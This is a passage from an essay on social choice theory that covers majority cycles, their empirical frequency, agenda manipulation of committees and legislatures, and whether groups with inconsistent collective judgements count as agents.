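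Economists have also proved that vetoes arise without assuming that the rule treats all options alike. These results keep unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and independence, but each needs something extra:

- Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein (1972) assumed *positive responsiveness*, which means that if two options are tied, one voter's shift towards either of them breaks the tie in its favour. With at least three options and four people, someone then has a veto.
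- Douglas Blair and Robert Pollak (1982) did without positive responsiveness but assumed at least four options, and no fewer options than people. Someone then has a veto over some pairs, and over nearly all of them if the options greatly outnumber the people.

Neither result applies when a large group uses a two-thirds rule to choose among three options. The rule isn't positively responsive, since one more vote usually leaves an undecided pair undecided, and there are far fewer options than people. A large electorate choosing among a few options can therefore avoid cycles without giving anyone a veto, if it accepts that some pairs will stay undecided. A small committee with a long list of proposals is much less able to do this.

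### When everyone sees the options along the same line

All these results assume that people may rank the options in any order. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting works well if their rankings have a certain structure.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three bears have to agree on the temperature of their porridge. Papa likes it as hot as possible and Mama as cold as possible. Baby likes it warm, but would rather have it hot than cold. The bears have different favourites, but their preferences are *single-peaked*, because we can put the options in one line, from cold to hot, on which every bear likes the options on either side of its favourite less the further away they are.

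This rules out cycles. Of any three options, one is on the left of the line, one in the middle and one on the right, and in any cycle a majority must prefer one of the ends to the middle. If a majority prefers left to middle, everyone in that majority must like right even less than middle, so they also prefer left to right. But the cycle also needs a majority to prefer right to left, so it can't be completed. The same argument works from the other end.

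If the number of voters is odd and no voter ranks two options equally, no majority vote can end in a tie, so ruling out cycles is enough to give the group a full ranking. The group's top option is the favourite of the median voter, who is in the middle when the voters are lined up by their favourites. For the bears, that option is Baby's warm porridge.

An even number of voters can produce ties that aren't transitive. Suppose one voter ranks three options C, A, B and another ranks them B, C, A. These rankings are single-peaked along the line B, C, A. A ties with B, and B ties with C, but both voters prefer C to A. This violates Arrow's ordering condition, though it isn't a strict cycle. The group can make its ranking transitive by adding a ballot, fixed in advance, that is also single-peaked along the line.

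Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that our committee's rankings are not single-peaked, however we arrange the options. Each option is some member's last choice, so whichever we put in the middle, some member prefers the options at both ends to it.

A group can avoid cycles even if its members' preferences are not single-peaked. Amartya Sen proved that majority preferences are transitive if, among every three options, there is one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. Some political theorists hope that discussion can bring a group closer to such a pattern by getting people to focus on the same issue. Evidence from deliberative polls, which survey people before and after discussion, is consistent with this. But discussion could also draw attention to a second issue that divides people differently, and then a single line might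 no longer fit everyone's preferences.

### How often do majorities form cycles?

Three people with strict rankings of three options can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. The cycle A over B, B over C, C over A needs three wins with at least two votes each, so at least six votes in all. Each person can support at most two of these wins, so everyone must support exactly two and each must leave out a different one. This happens only when the three rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB. There are six ways to assign these rankings to the three people. The reverse cycle can also arise in six ways, so 12 of the 216 profiles, or 5.6 per cent, produce a cycle.

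If every ranking is equally likely, the chance of a cycle among three options rises towards 8.8 per cent as the number of voters grows. Adding options raises the chance more than adding voters does. In simulations with 25 voters, the chance that no option beats all the others was 8.4 per cent with three options and 47.5 per cent with ten. But real voters don't choose their rankings at random, and even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much rarer.

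Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet’s paradox*, reviewed 37 studies covering 265 elections, of which 25 (9.4 per cent) had a cycle. This rate may be too high, since researchers are more likely to write about an election if it has a cycle.

In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, the best recent count, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) avoid this problem by applying one method to surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. Over 424,000 respondents rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking, then compared every pair of parties or candidates by majority.

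None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that left it without a winner, and only one of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011. That cycle disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella weighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters. They also looked for cycles among parties that lost to the overall winner. Of 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, only five formed a cycle.

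A sample might miss a cycle by chance, so Barbaro and Kurella redrew each sample 10,000 times. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, no redrawn sample had a cycle. They got much the same result when they added random noise to the ratings and when they filled in missing ratings differently.

Single-peaked preferences explain only part of this, because in samples this large almost every possible ranking turns up. The important fact seems to be that some rankings are much more common than others. People tend to give lower ratings to parties further from them politically, so they rarely put a centrist party last. In the survey of the 2017 Dutch election, about 80 per cent of respondents had single-peaked rankings of three leading parties. The centre-left D66 beat the conservative VVD by only 15 respondents, and the VVD beat the GreenLeft by only 8. To reverse both results and create a cycle,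 a redrawn sample would need many more people who ranked the GreenLeft first, the VVD second and D66 last. Only 5 per cent of respondents had that ranking, and extra people with most other rankings would help reverse one result but make the other harder to reverse.

Ranked ballots give a similar picture for public elections. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for elections in which no candidate beat all the others, which can happen because of a tie as well as a cycle:

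| Data | Elections | No overall winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australia | 328 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | about 26 per cent |

Both American cases were real cycles. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by fewer than 50.

The online polls are very different, partly because many have few voters and a long list of options. Those that had an overall winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options. Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, counted cycles separately in an earlier set of about 10,000 polls. He found them in 17 per cent of polls with at least 10 votes, but in only 2.1 per cent of those with at least 100.

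Other kinds of ranking produce even more cycles. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers sports results as well as votes, and 86 per cent of its "elections" had an option that beat all the others. Among rankings of cities, only 37 per cent did. In another 28 per cent, at least one city lost to none of its rivals but tied with some. In the remaining third or so, every city lost to at least one other.

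Cycles are rare in national elections, but that is weak evidence that they are rare in committees. Voters in those elections choose among a few parties that most of them can place from left to right. A small board choosing among a dozen unrelated projects is more like the online polls.

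## Can a group with cyclic preferences be exploited or steered to any outcome?

Suppose the three-member committee rents office A and could move to office B or C. Its members have the same rankings that produced the majority cycle. A-minus is office A at $25 more a month in rent, and every member ranks it just below A.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | B | C | A |
| Second | C | A | A-minus |
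| Third | A | A-minus | B |
| Fourth | A-minus | B | C |

A broker who would keep the extra rent suggests one move at a time, and the committee votes on each. If the members don't look ahead, members 1 and 2 vote to move from A to C, then members 1 and 3 from C to B, and finally members 2 and 3 from B to A-minus. The committee is then back in its old office at a higher rent. A-minus is *Pareto-dominated*, meaning that every member prefers some other available option, in this case A.

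Every member lost overall, even though a majority gained from each move. Each member moved up one place in their own ranking in two of the votes and fell from their first choice to their last in the other. Member 3 fell in the first vote, member 2 in the second and member 1 in the third.

The majority's preferences over these four options exactly match Mr. S.'s preferences over his posts. So the pumps that work on him have counterparts that work on the committee, even though no member has cyclic preferences.

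### Members who see every vote coming

If any refusal ended the voting, members with foresight would move to C and stop there, as Mr. S. did. So the broker uses the upfront form of the pump. He proposes A-minus first, then B if the committee rejects A-minus, then C if it also rejects B. The voting ends as soon as a proposal passes, and the committee keeps A if all three fail. Every member knows the whole sequence and how the others rank the offices.

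| Proposal | If it passes, they get | If it fails, they end with | In favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third: C | C | A | Members 1 and 2 | Passes |
| Second: B | B | C | Members 1 and 3 | Passes |
| First: A-minus | A-minus | B | Members 2 and 3 | Passes |

Members 2 and 3 vote for the higher rent because they correctly expect to end up in B otherwise. Member 1 votes against it and loses. Nobody has misjudged anything or voted against their own interests, but all three would rather have A, which the committee could have kept by rejecting every proposal.

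The group pump requires more knowledge than the pump for one person. Mr. S. only had to predict his own choices, but each member has to predict how the two others will vote. Member 2 likes C best, so if she thought the proposal to move to B might fail, she could reasonably risk voting against the higher rent.

The broker is using the *successive procedure*, in which a chair puts complete proposals to the vote one at a time and the first to win a majority is final. Most parliaments in continental Europe use some version of it. The political scientist Nicholas Miller proved in 1977 that when members have foresight, whoever sets the order can use this procedure to get any option in the top cycle.

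Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, explains why foresight doesn't prevent this. Farsighted members reach the same result as short-sighted members who vote on the same options, two at a time, in reverse order. The short-sighted committee went from A to C to B to A-minus. The farsighted members work through the same sequence in their heads, starting from the last vote, and accept A-minus immediately.

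The broker also needs complete control over what the committee votes on. Suppose a member could remove the rent increase from the broker's first proposal. Everyone would support the change, and the first vote would then be on keeping A at the old rent. Members 2 and 3 prefer that to B, so it would pass and the broker would get nothing.

### Making each survivor face the next option

Legislatures in English-speaking countries mostly use the *amendment procedure*. Members vote between two options, then between the winner and a third, and so on until every option has been considered. For example, they might first vote on whether to amend a bill, and then on whether to pass the bill in its final form or keep things as they are.

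This procedure doesn't protect short-sighted members. If A meets C, the winner meets B, and the winner of that vote meets A-minus, the committee again ends with A-minus. Members with foresight, however, know that B would lose to A-minus in the last vote, while C would win. So when C meets B, member 1 votes for C, although B is her favourite. Member 2 also votes for C, and the committee ends with C.

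Changing the order wouldn't help the broker. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, finds the result using a quick method worked out by Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast. A list starts with the option that enters the voting last. The other options are considered from the latest to the earliest, and each is added only if a majority prefers it to everything already on the list. The last option added wins.

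A-minus can't win in any order. For it to win, a majority would have to prefer it to everything else on the list, so the list could contain only B besides A-minus. But a majority prefers A to both B and A-minus, so A would join the list when its turn came. If A joined before A-minus's turn, it would keep A-minus off the list, and if A joined afterwards, A-minus would no longer be the last option added.

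The argument works because A covers A-minus, meaning that A beats A-minus and everything A-minus beats. Miller proved in 1980 that farsighted members using this procedure always choose from the uncovered set. That rules out every Pareto-dominated option. If everyone prefers A to A-minus, anyone who prefers A-minus to a third option also prefers A to that option, so A wins at least as many votes as A-minus against any rival.

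The order still matters, though. In this committee, the result depends on which option enters last:

| Enters last | Farsighted members choose |
|---|---|
| A | C |
| B | A |
| C | B |
| A-minus | C |

A chair can therefore get A, B or C. Banks proved that whenever no option beats all the others, at least three can win if the chair picks the right order. Miller, Grofman and Feld call the possible winners the *Banks set*. It can be smaller than the uncovered set. In an example from Banks, six of nine options are uncovered but only five can win.

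Parliamentary rules usually require the status quo to enter last. This protects even short-sighted members from the broker, because A-minus would have to beat A in the final vote and everyone would vote for A. The successive procedure also leaves the status quo until last, but members accept or reject A-minus before A comes up, so they never choose directly between the two.

### Promising not to take the better office

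The members could also protect themselves by making a pact, and one reliable promise would be enough. Suppose member 2 is certain to keep a promise to vote for A over C. A would then win the last vote. Knowing this, members 2 and 3 would reject B in the second vote, and all three would reject A-minus in the first, saving the committee $25 a month.

This is the group's version of resolute choice. Member 2 has to vote for the option she likes less, just as Mr. S. had to refuse C at the last offer. She has a better reason than he did, because the other members are relying on her. A group can also make its promises binding by signing a contract or changing its rules, whereas nothing tied Mr. S. to his plan.

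But the members may not agree on which pact to make. Members 1 and 2 both prefer C to A, so they may make a pact in which member 1 promises to reject B in the second vote, which would make C the result. Member 1 likes B best, however, and can get it by breaking her promise.

Miller describes the same difficulty among legislators who trade votes. Each must trust the others to keep the deal, but when majority preferences form a cycle, some majority can always gain by switching to another deal. Our committee could move from a pact on A to one on C, then to one on B, and back to A. A binding pact would stop this, but the members would have to sign it before someone made a better offer.

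### Betting against a group that has no cycle

A group may seem open to exploitation even if its preferences don't form a cycle. In 2001 Rabinowicz suggested to Luc Bovens that a puzzle about hats could provide a *Dutch book* (a set of bets that guarantees a loss) against individually rational people. *Four brides for twelve brothers* (Bovens 2006) tells a fanciful story with the same structure.

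In *A Dutch book for group decision-making?*, Rabinowicz and Bovens (2009) describe three people who sit in the dark and each get a black or a white hat at random. The chance that the hats are not all the same colour is 3/4. A bookmaker offers to sell one $3 bet that pays $4 if the hats are not all the same colour. This is a fair price, so someone buys the bet.

The light then comes on, and everyone can see the other two hats but not their own. At least one person always sees two hats that match. For her, whether all three match depends only on her own hat, so the chance that they don't is now 1/2. The bookmaker offers to buy the same bet for $2. That also looks fair to her, but if she sells, the two $4 payments cancel out. The group has paid $3 and received $2, so it loses $1 whatever the colours are.

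Rabinowicz and Bovens show that she should turn down the second bet. Suppose everyone who sees matching hats offers to sell, and the bookmaker picks one of them at random. If all three hats are the same, all three people offer, so she has only a one-in-three chance of making the sale and winning $2. If hers is different, only she offers, and she is certain to lose $2. On average she loses about 67 cents.

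She also should not always offer to sell if she cares about the group's total winnings. When the hats all match, somebody else will make the sale anyway, so the group loses nothing if she stays out. When the hats differ, staying out saves the group $2. The only stable arrangement in which everyone follows the same policy is for nobody to sell, and then the bookmaker has no guaranteed profit.

If the bookmaker improved the second offer slightly, each person should sometimes offer to sell. People who cared only about their own winnings would offer more often than was good for the group, just as fishermen who care only about their own catch send out too many boats.

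The hat players face a sure loss because they have different information and decide separately, as *Bets on Hats* (2012) also points out. They can avoid it just by thinking about what the others will do. The committee members already fully know each other's preferences and have thought about how everyone will vote, yet they still pay the higher rent.

Rabinowicz and Bovens would not be surprised if a group of purely self-interested people ended up with a loss, because that happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They would find a loss more worrying if everyone were trying to do what was best for the group. The committee could be such a group, since its members might all rank the offices by how well they would suit the whole committee and still disagree. The broker could then get them to accept A-minus even though they all agreed that it was worse for the committee than A. Whether this would make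 the committee itself irrational depends on whether it is an agent.

### From any policy to any other

The broker can't move the committee beyond its four options. But in 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that when policies can vary in two or more ways, a chair can almost always lead short-sighted voters from any policy to any other.

The theorem treats policies as points in a space, such as a plane with park spending on one axis and road spending on the other. Each voter has a favourite point and prefers policies closer to it. The result holds unless some policy is unbeaten, which almost never happens with two or more dimensions. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to much more varied preferences, requiring only that they change smoothly from one policy to the next and that no two voters' preferences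 match exactly in any region.

Suppose three councillors are deciding how many millions to spend on parks and roads. Councillor 1 wants to spend 10 on each, councillor 2 wants 22 on parks and 10 on roads, and councillor 3 wants 16 on parks and 20 on roads. The city now spends 16 on parks and 13 on roads. The chair proposes three changes in turn:

| Parks, roads | Distance from 1's favourite | Distance from 2's favourite | Distance from 3's favourite | In favour |
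|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 13 (current) | 6.7 | 6.7 | 7.0 | |
| 16, 8 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 12.0 | Councillors 1 and 2 |
| 26, 14 | 16.5 | 5.7 | 11.7 | Councillors 2 and 3 |
| 7, 25 | 15.3 | 21.2 | 10.3 | Councillors 1 and 3 |

After three votes, every councillor is further from their favourite than at the start. The chair could continue, since some majority would always prefer another policy even further out. McKelvey notes that such agendas can reach almost any point, including Pareto-dominated ones.

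### What stops a chair from doing this

Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, point out that this works only if the chair knows every voter's preferences. The voters must also support even tiny improvements, as councillor 3 did when the distance fell from 12.0 to 11.7. And they must vote without looking ahead, which is easiest to arrange if the chair reveals one proposal at a time.

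If the agenda setter has to announce the whole agenda in advance, voters can look ahead to later votes. Shepsle and Weingast proved in 1984 that, under the amendment procedure, he then can't get voters to adopt any policy that the status quo covers. All three councillors prefer the current budget to spending 7 on parks and 25 on roads, so the current budget covers that policy and farsighted councillors would never adopt it.

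A rule that the status quo must enter last restricts the chair even more. The final vote is then between the status quo and one other policy, so he can only replace the status quo with a policy that a majority prefers to it. He might as well offer his favourite among those policies as a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal.

Even with short-sighted voters and no such rule, a chair may need an impractical number of votes to reach an extreme policy. Feld and colleagues measure this with the *yolk*, the smallest circle that every median line touches or crosses. A *median line* is a line across the map with no more than half of the voters' favourite points on either side. If all the median lines meet at one point, the yolk is that point, and no majority prefers any other policy to it.

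For the three councillors, the yolk has a radius of about 3.4, so one vote can move the group at most twice that distance, or about 6.8, further from the yolk's centre. Getting from the current budget to a policy 100 away from the centre would therefore take at least 15 votes, and more if the yolk were smaller. The proposals would also have to swing back and forth across the map, which might make the councillors suspicious of the chair. In practice, Feld and colleagues expect most groups to end up near the middle.

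These limits depend on the procedure as well as the voters. Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987), in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, argue that the reassuring results about farsighted voters depend largely on assuming the amendment procedure. Agendas in the US Congress often have a different form, and once other common forms are allowed, a chair has more influence even over farsighted voters. The broker's success with the successive procedure is a simple example.

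But the chair often doesn't control every proposal. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton study agendas that form when people choose strategically what to put to the vote. They find that the outcome can then be predicted precisely, in contrast with the chaos that McKelvey's theorem suggests.

### The flying club's aeroplanes

The economist Charles Plott and the lawyer Michael Levine tried agenda control on a real group. They belonged to a large flying club that was about to vote on how many aircraft to have and of which kinds. They designed an agenda to lead the club to the fleet they preferred, and the club chose it. They then tested the method on committees in a laboratory. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they conclude that someone can sometimes control a group's decision through the agenda alone, although they could not yet say exactly when.

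Such influence doesn't require a cycle. Suppose two members of a five-person club want a small fleet, two want a large one, and one wants a medium one. The other four rank the medium fleet second, so it would beat either alternative by three votes to two. But if the chair first asks whether to buy the medium fleet, and short-sighted members vote for it only if it is their favourite, it loses by four votes to one. The club then chooses between small and large, and the member who wanted the medium fleet has the deciding vote.

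Foresight would solve this problem. If everyone knew that the small fleet would win the last vote, the two members who wanted a large fleet would support the medium one, and it would pass. Miller shows that in any agenda made up of yes-or-no votes, if one option beats every other, farsighted members choose it whatever the order. A chair can therefore steer farsighted members only when no option beats all the others, which, ties aside, means there is a majority cycle at the top.

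It therefore matters how much foresight real voters have. Plott and Levine's results suggest that a chair can often exploit voters' lack of foresight. Legislators know each other's views much better than members of a flying club do, but they may have other reasons not to vote strategically.

### Does agenda control make voting meaningless?

In the 1950s, Democrats in the US House of Representatives proposed a bill to give the states federal money for schools. Representative Adam Clayton Powell proposed an amendment to deny the money to states with segregated schools. Miller illustrates what may have happened with the following preferences, in which no single group has a majority but any two together do:

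| | Northern Democrats | Southern Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Amended bill | Original bill | No bill |
| Second | Original bill | No bill | Amended bill |
| Third | No bill | Amended bill | Original bill |

One majority prefers the amended bill to the original, another prefers the original to no bill, and a third majority prefers no bill to the amended one. Northern Democrats and Republicans passed the amendment, and then Southern Democrats and Republicans defeated the amended bill.

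The Northern Democrats preferred the original bill to no bill, and they could have got it by voting against the amendment. But the amendment was meant to discourage segregation, and their supporters at home might not have forgiven them for opposing it.

The political scientist William Riker concluded from cases like this, in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), that we should not treat the result of a vote as the will of the people. When majority preferences form a cycle, he argued, the result depends on the agenda and on who votes strategically, and we usually can't tell from the result whether this has happened. He still valued elections, but only because they allow voters to remove officials.

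Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003) by re-examining Riker's historical examples, including the Powell amendment and the Wilmot Proviso of 1846, a proposal to ban slavery in territory acquired from Mexico. Riker had to infer the legislators' full rankings from limited evidence. Mackie argued that Riker's inferences were wrong and that more plausible rankings contained no cycle.

The Powell case shows why the voting record alone can't settle the dispute. The House had three options but held only two votes, and Miller points out that votes under the amendment procedure can never reveal a cycle. Suppose the Republicans actually preferred the original bill to the amended one, and voted for the amendment only because they knew it would kill the bill. The votes would have been the same, but there would have been no cycle, because the original bill would have beaten both alternatives.

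Mackie seems closer to the truth than Riker about elections with many voters, because Barbaro and Kurella rarely found cycles in them. Riker's worry is more serious for small committees with long lists of options, where cycles are probably more common. But even if Mackie is right about every historical case, clever agenda-setting can still defeat what a majority wants. The House ended up with no school bill, although on either account of the Republicans' preferences a majority preferred the original bill to none.

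## Must a group have acyclic preferences to count as an agent?

We can blame Mr. S.'s preferences when he pays $25 for a post he already had, but it is less clear what to blame when the committee pays extra rent for its own office. None of its members has cyclic preferences, and the committee itself may not have preferences. Arrow's critics raised this problem soon after his theorem appeared. One of his conditions, which he called *collective rationality*, is that a group's preferences must form a ranking. In 1954 the economist James Buchanan asked why anyone should expect that of a group.

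### Arrow and Buchanan on collective rationality

According to the Public Choice Society (2024), people took Arrow to have shown that democracy, meaning majority voting, could not work. Buchanan thought they were applying the wrong test. In his article *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, he distinguished two views of a group. On the first, only individuals have values, so it makes no sense to ask whether a group's choices are rational. On the second, the group is a kind of organism with its own values. We can then ask whether it acts rationally, but we should judge it by those values rather than by adding up what its members want.

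Buchanan held the first view. He wrote that voting and markets rest on an individualism which "presumes no social utility" (reprinted in DBx 2017, *Quotation of the Day*). He and Gordon Tullock returned to the question in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962, Econlib). They point out that in private life the person who makes a choice is also the person it is for. With a group, we have to decide whether "rational" describes the group, judged by some goal of its own, or only the members, each judged by their own goals.

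Arrow answered in the second edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1963) that he wanted collective rationality so that a group's final choice would not depend on the path it took to get there, not because he was treating society as a large person. When short-sighted committee members compare offices A, B and C two at a time, whichever office they leave until last wins. They can object to that without believing that the committee has a mind.

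This is a good reply to Buchanan, but it doesn't support everything Arrow's condition requires. Charles Plott showed in 1973 that a group's choices can be independent of the path even if its preferences are not transitive. Suppose the committee rejects an office only when there is another available office that every member prefers. From A, A-minus, B and C, it rejects A-minus and keeps the other three, however it divides up the comparisons. Yet it prefers A to A-minus while having no preference between either of them and B, which violates transitivity.

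A strict cycle, by contrast, always makes the result depend on the path. So Arrow's argument supports acyclicity but not full transitivity. The drawback of Plott's kind of rule is that the committee still has three offices to choose from.

### Could a cycle protect the losers?

Buchanan also thought cycles could be good for a group. A minority can tolerate losing a vote if a different majority may later reverse the result. If one majority had a fixed ranking and always got its way, the minority would lose permanently.

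Nicholas Miller developed this idea in *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983). Many political scientists believed that democracies are stable when people divide along different lines on different issues, so that nobody loses every time. Miller pointed out that this pattern of disagreement also tends to produce majority cycles. These cycles give the losers a reason to keep following the rules, because they can hope to break up the winning coalition.

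Suppose three people decide each year by majority vote how to divide $300, and each wants as much as possible:

| Division | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $200 | $100 | $0 |
| Y | $0 | $200 | $100 |
| Z | $100 | $0 | $200 |

Majorities prefer Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z. Member 3 gets nothing under X, but she can win member 2 over by proposing Y. If members 1 and 2 had an unbreakable alliance and took $150 each, she would get nothing every year.

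This protection works only if the group can reopen its decisions. Defeats can also be shared out without a cycle. Suppose three members vote on three unrelated issues that matter equally to all of them, and each member is in the minority on a different issue. Everyone gets their way on two of the three issues, and no majority prefers any other combination of results. Still, Buchanan and Miller give members a reason to tolerate cycles that doesn't apply to Mr. S., because he has no minority to protect.

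### What makes a group an agent?

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups, such as courts, companies and expert committees, are agents in their own right even though they consist only of people organised in a certain way. They reject Buchanan's choice between treating a group as separate individuals and treating it as an organism.

Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, traces their definition of an agent to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this definition, something is an agent if we can best interpret its behaviour by crediting it with beliefs and desires and expecting it to act on them rationally. We do this with a company when we predict that it will raise its prices because it wants to protect its profits and believes that its costs are rising. What the agent is made of doesn't matter, but it has to meet three standards:

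- Its attitudes are consistent with each other.
- Its beliefs reliably fit the facts, given the available evidence.
- It acts on its beliefs and desires, which in a group means that members can act on its behalf.

A group can easily fail the first standard even if all its members meet it. Suppose the committee is deciding whether to leave its office. Let p be "the landlord will raise the rent" and q be "we should move". The members vote on p, on "if p then q", and on q. Logicians count "if p then q" as false only when p is true and q is false.

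| | p | If p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | True | True | True |
| Member 2 | True | False | False |
| Member 3 | False | True | False |
| Majority | True | True | False |

Each member's judgements are consistent, but majorities hold that the rent will rise, that the committee should move if it rises, and that the committee shouldn't move. Pettit calls this the *discursive dilemma*.

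The discursive dilemma closely resembles a majority cycle. In both, a different pair of members makes up the majority on each question, and no pair agrees on everything. We can turn the cycle into a discursive dilemma by having the members vote on the propositions "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A".

The judgements in the table contradict each other by logic alone, but the three judgements about A, B and C do so only if "better than" can't be cyclic, which defenders of cyclic preferences deny. List and Pettit's first standard therefore rules out cyclic preferences only with a further argument that cycles are irrational.

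### How a group can restore consistency

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule for combining judgements on logically connected propositions can meet four conditions:

- It works whatever consistent judgements the members hold.
- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgements.
- It counts every member equally.
- It settles each proposition by the votes on that proposition alone, and in the same way for all of them.

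The last condition, *systematicity*, is closely related to Arrow's independence condition. List and Pettit think a group should drop it, because dropping any other condition would be worse. For example, a group that votes on k propositions can guarantee consistency by requiring a majority of more than (k − 1)/k, the same fraction that rules out cycles among k options, but this leaves many questions undecided. Giving some members more weight than others would be undemocratic, and the group would lose information that the others have.

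A group that drops systematicity can use a *premise-based procedure*. The members vote only on the premises, here p and "if p then q", and the group accepts whatever follows from the results. The committee therefore accepts q and moves, although two of its three members think it shouldn't.

Pettit gives a more striking example, in which a project is worth doing only if it meets three conditions, and each member thinks it fails a different one. For each condition, a majority thinks the project meets it, so under the premise-based procedure the group approves a project that every member rejects.

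A *conclusion-based procedure* starts from the vote on q instead. The committee stays where it is, but it has to give up one of the premises, and the vote on q doesn't determine which. A third procedure selects the consistent set of judgements closest to the members' own. In this case it produces a three-way tie, because adopting any one member's judgements means overriding two judgements of each of the others. Moen expects it to give the same result as the premise-based procedure.

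Since the same votes can lead to different results under different procedures, List and Pettit conclude that we can't explain what the group thinks just by listing what its members think. This is the main reason they regard the group as an agent in its own right.

The premise-based procedure is less helpful with a preference cycle. The committee could treat "A is better than B" and "B is better than C" as premises and conclude that A is better than C, even though a majority prefers C to A. But it could just as well start from a different two of the three comparisons and reach a different ranking. The rent is a reason for moving, but none of these comparisons between offices is a reason for another. Whoever chooses the premises therefore also chooses the ranking, which brings back the problem Arrow wanted to avoid.

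### Is it inconsistency or only disagreement?

Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, asks why these results should trouble a group. Suppose a television station surveys three viewers. Two want Olympic diving to replace either *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*, but two want to keep *Game of Thrones* and two want to keep *Mad Men*. A different pair of viewers makes up each majority, so the viewers disagree but none of them is confused.

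If the same is true of a court or a committee, its "inconsistency" is a problem only if we already assume it is a single agent. Buchanan and the economist Richard Wagner made a related point about politicians in 1977 (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2020). Because a different majority forms on each issue, a politician who tries to keep a majority happy need not act as rationally as we expect people to in their private choices.

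Townsend finds an answer to this in Pettit's work. Unlike the viewers, the judges on a court have a shared purpose. Each judge intends that they decide cases together, and they can't do so if the court holds both that a defendant is liable and that he isn't. So each has a reason to make the court's judgements consistent, whether or not the court is already an agent. The viewers would have such a reason too if they pooled their money and bought the television station. The members of the office committee already have one, since they have to share an office.

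Townsend still doubts that Pettit can explain how the group responds to this pressure, because adopting a new procedure seems to require an existing agent. But people can set up a company by each signing its constitution. The members of a committee could agree to a premise-based procedure in the same way, each acting as an individual.

### Members who vote strategically

Moen argues against List and Pettit's claim that a group with such a procedure controls its own attitudes. Suppose a university committee will grant tenure to an academic only if she is both a good researcher and a good teacher.

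| | Good researcher? | Good teacher? | Tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |

If everyone votes sincerely under the premise-based procedure, the academic gets tenure. But if members 2 and 3 care most about the decision, they can prevent this by lying. Member 2 votes that the academic is a bad researcher, member 3 votes that she is a bad teacher, and the committee denies her tenure.

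The conclusion-based procedure gives members an incentive to lie if they care most about the reasons the committee endorses. Member 2 wants the committee to call the candidate a good researcher, and member 3 wants it to call her a good teacher. A vote against tenure would force the committee to deny one of these claims, so both vote for tenure.

| Procedure | Members care most about the reasons | Members care most about the decision |
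|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | Tenure | No tenure |
| Conclusion-based | Tenure | No tenure |

Changing the procedure makes no difference, but changing what the members care about does. Moen concludes that the members control the committee's judgements, and that we can explain these judgements better without treating the committee as an agent.

Strategic voting can also lead a group to adopt views that conflict with the facts. In another of Moen's examples, a political party bases its climate policy on several premises, one of which is that greenhouse gases cause global warming. All three members believe this, but two of them oppose cutting emissions, so they vote against every premise. As a result, the party officially denies that greenhouse gases cause global warming.

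List and Pettit suggest two remedies for strategic voting by members. One is to choose a procedure that suits what the members care about, such as the conclusion-based procedure if they care about the decision. Moen replies that the members' preferences would still determine the result. The other is to encourage honesty, for example by building a culture in which people approve of sincere votes and disapprove of insincere ones. Moen accepts that the group would then control its attitudes in the way List and Pettit describe, but doubts that this would happen often. Members would have to know each other's real opinions, and a majority that gained by lying would be unlikely to disapprove of it.

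They could also reply that the party is still easy to interpret as an agent. It behaves like a person who denies an inconvenient fact because he dislikes what follows from it, and we have no trouble predicting such people. Moen thinks something in the agent's surroundings must explain a false belief, such as evidence that is misleading or hard to obtain. This requirement would rule out wishful thinking in individuals as well.

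Moen's examples also have only two possible decisions, so there is always one that a majority prefers. In a majority cycle, every option loses to another, and the procedure can matter even when all the members vote strategically. The farsighted members of the office committee ended with A-minus under the successive procedure, but could never end with it under the amendment procedure. So in a cycle, the members' preferences alone don't determine what the group does. This doesn't prove that the committee is an agent, since we can still explain the result by describing the members and the rules they follow.

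### Must group agents be rational at all?

In *Must Group Agents Be Rational?*, a critical notice of List and Pettit's book, Sugden (2012) raises the more basic question of whether a group must be rational to be an agent. Most people have some inconsistent beliefs, and nobody concludes that they aren't agents. Mr. S. is clearly an agent, even though his preferences about jobs are cyclic. If a person can be an agent despite such a cycle, it isn't obvious why a committee can't.

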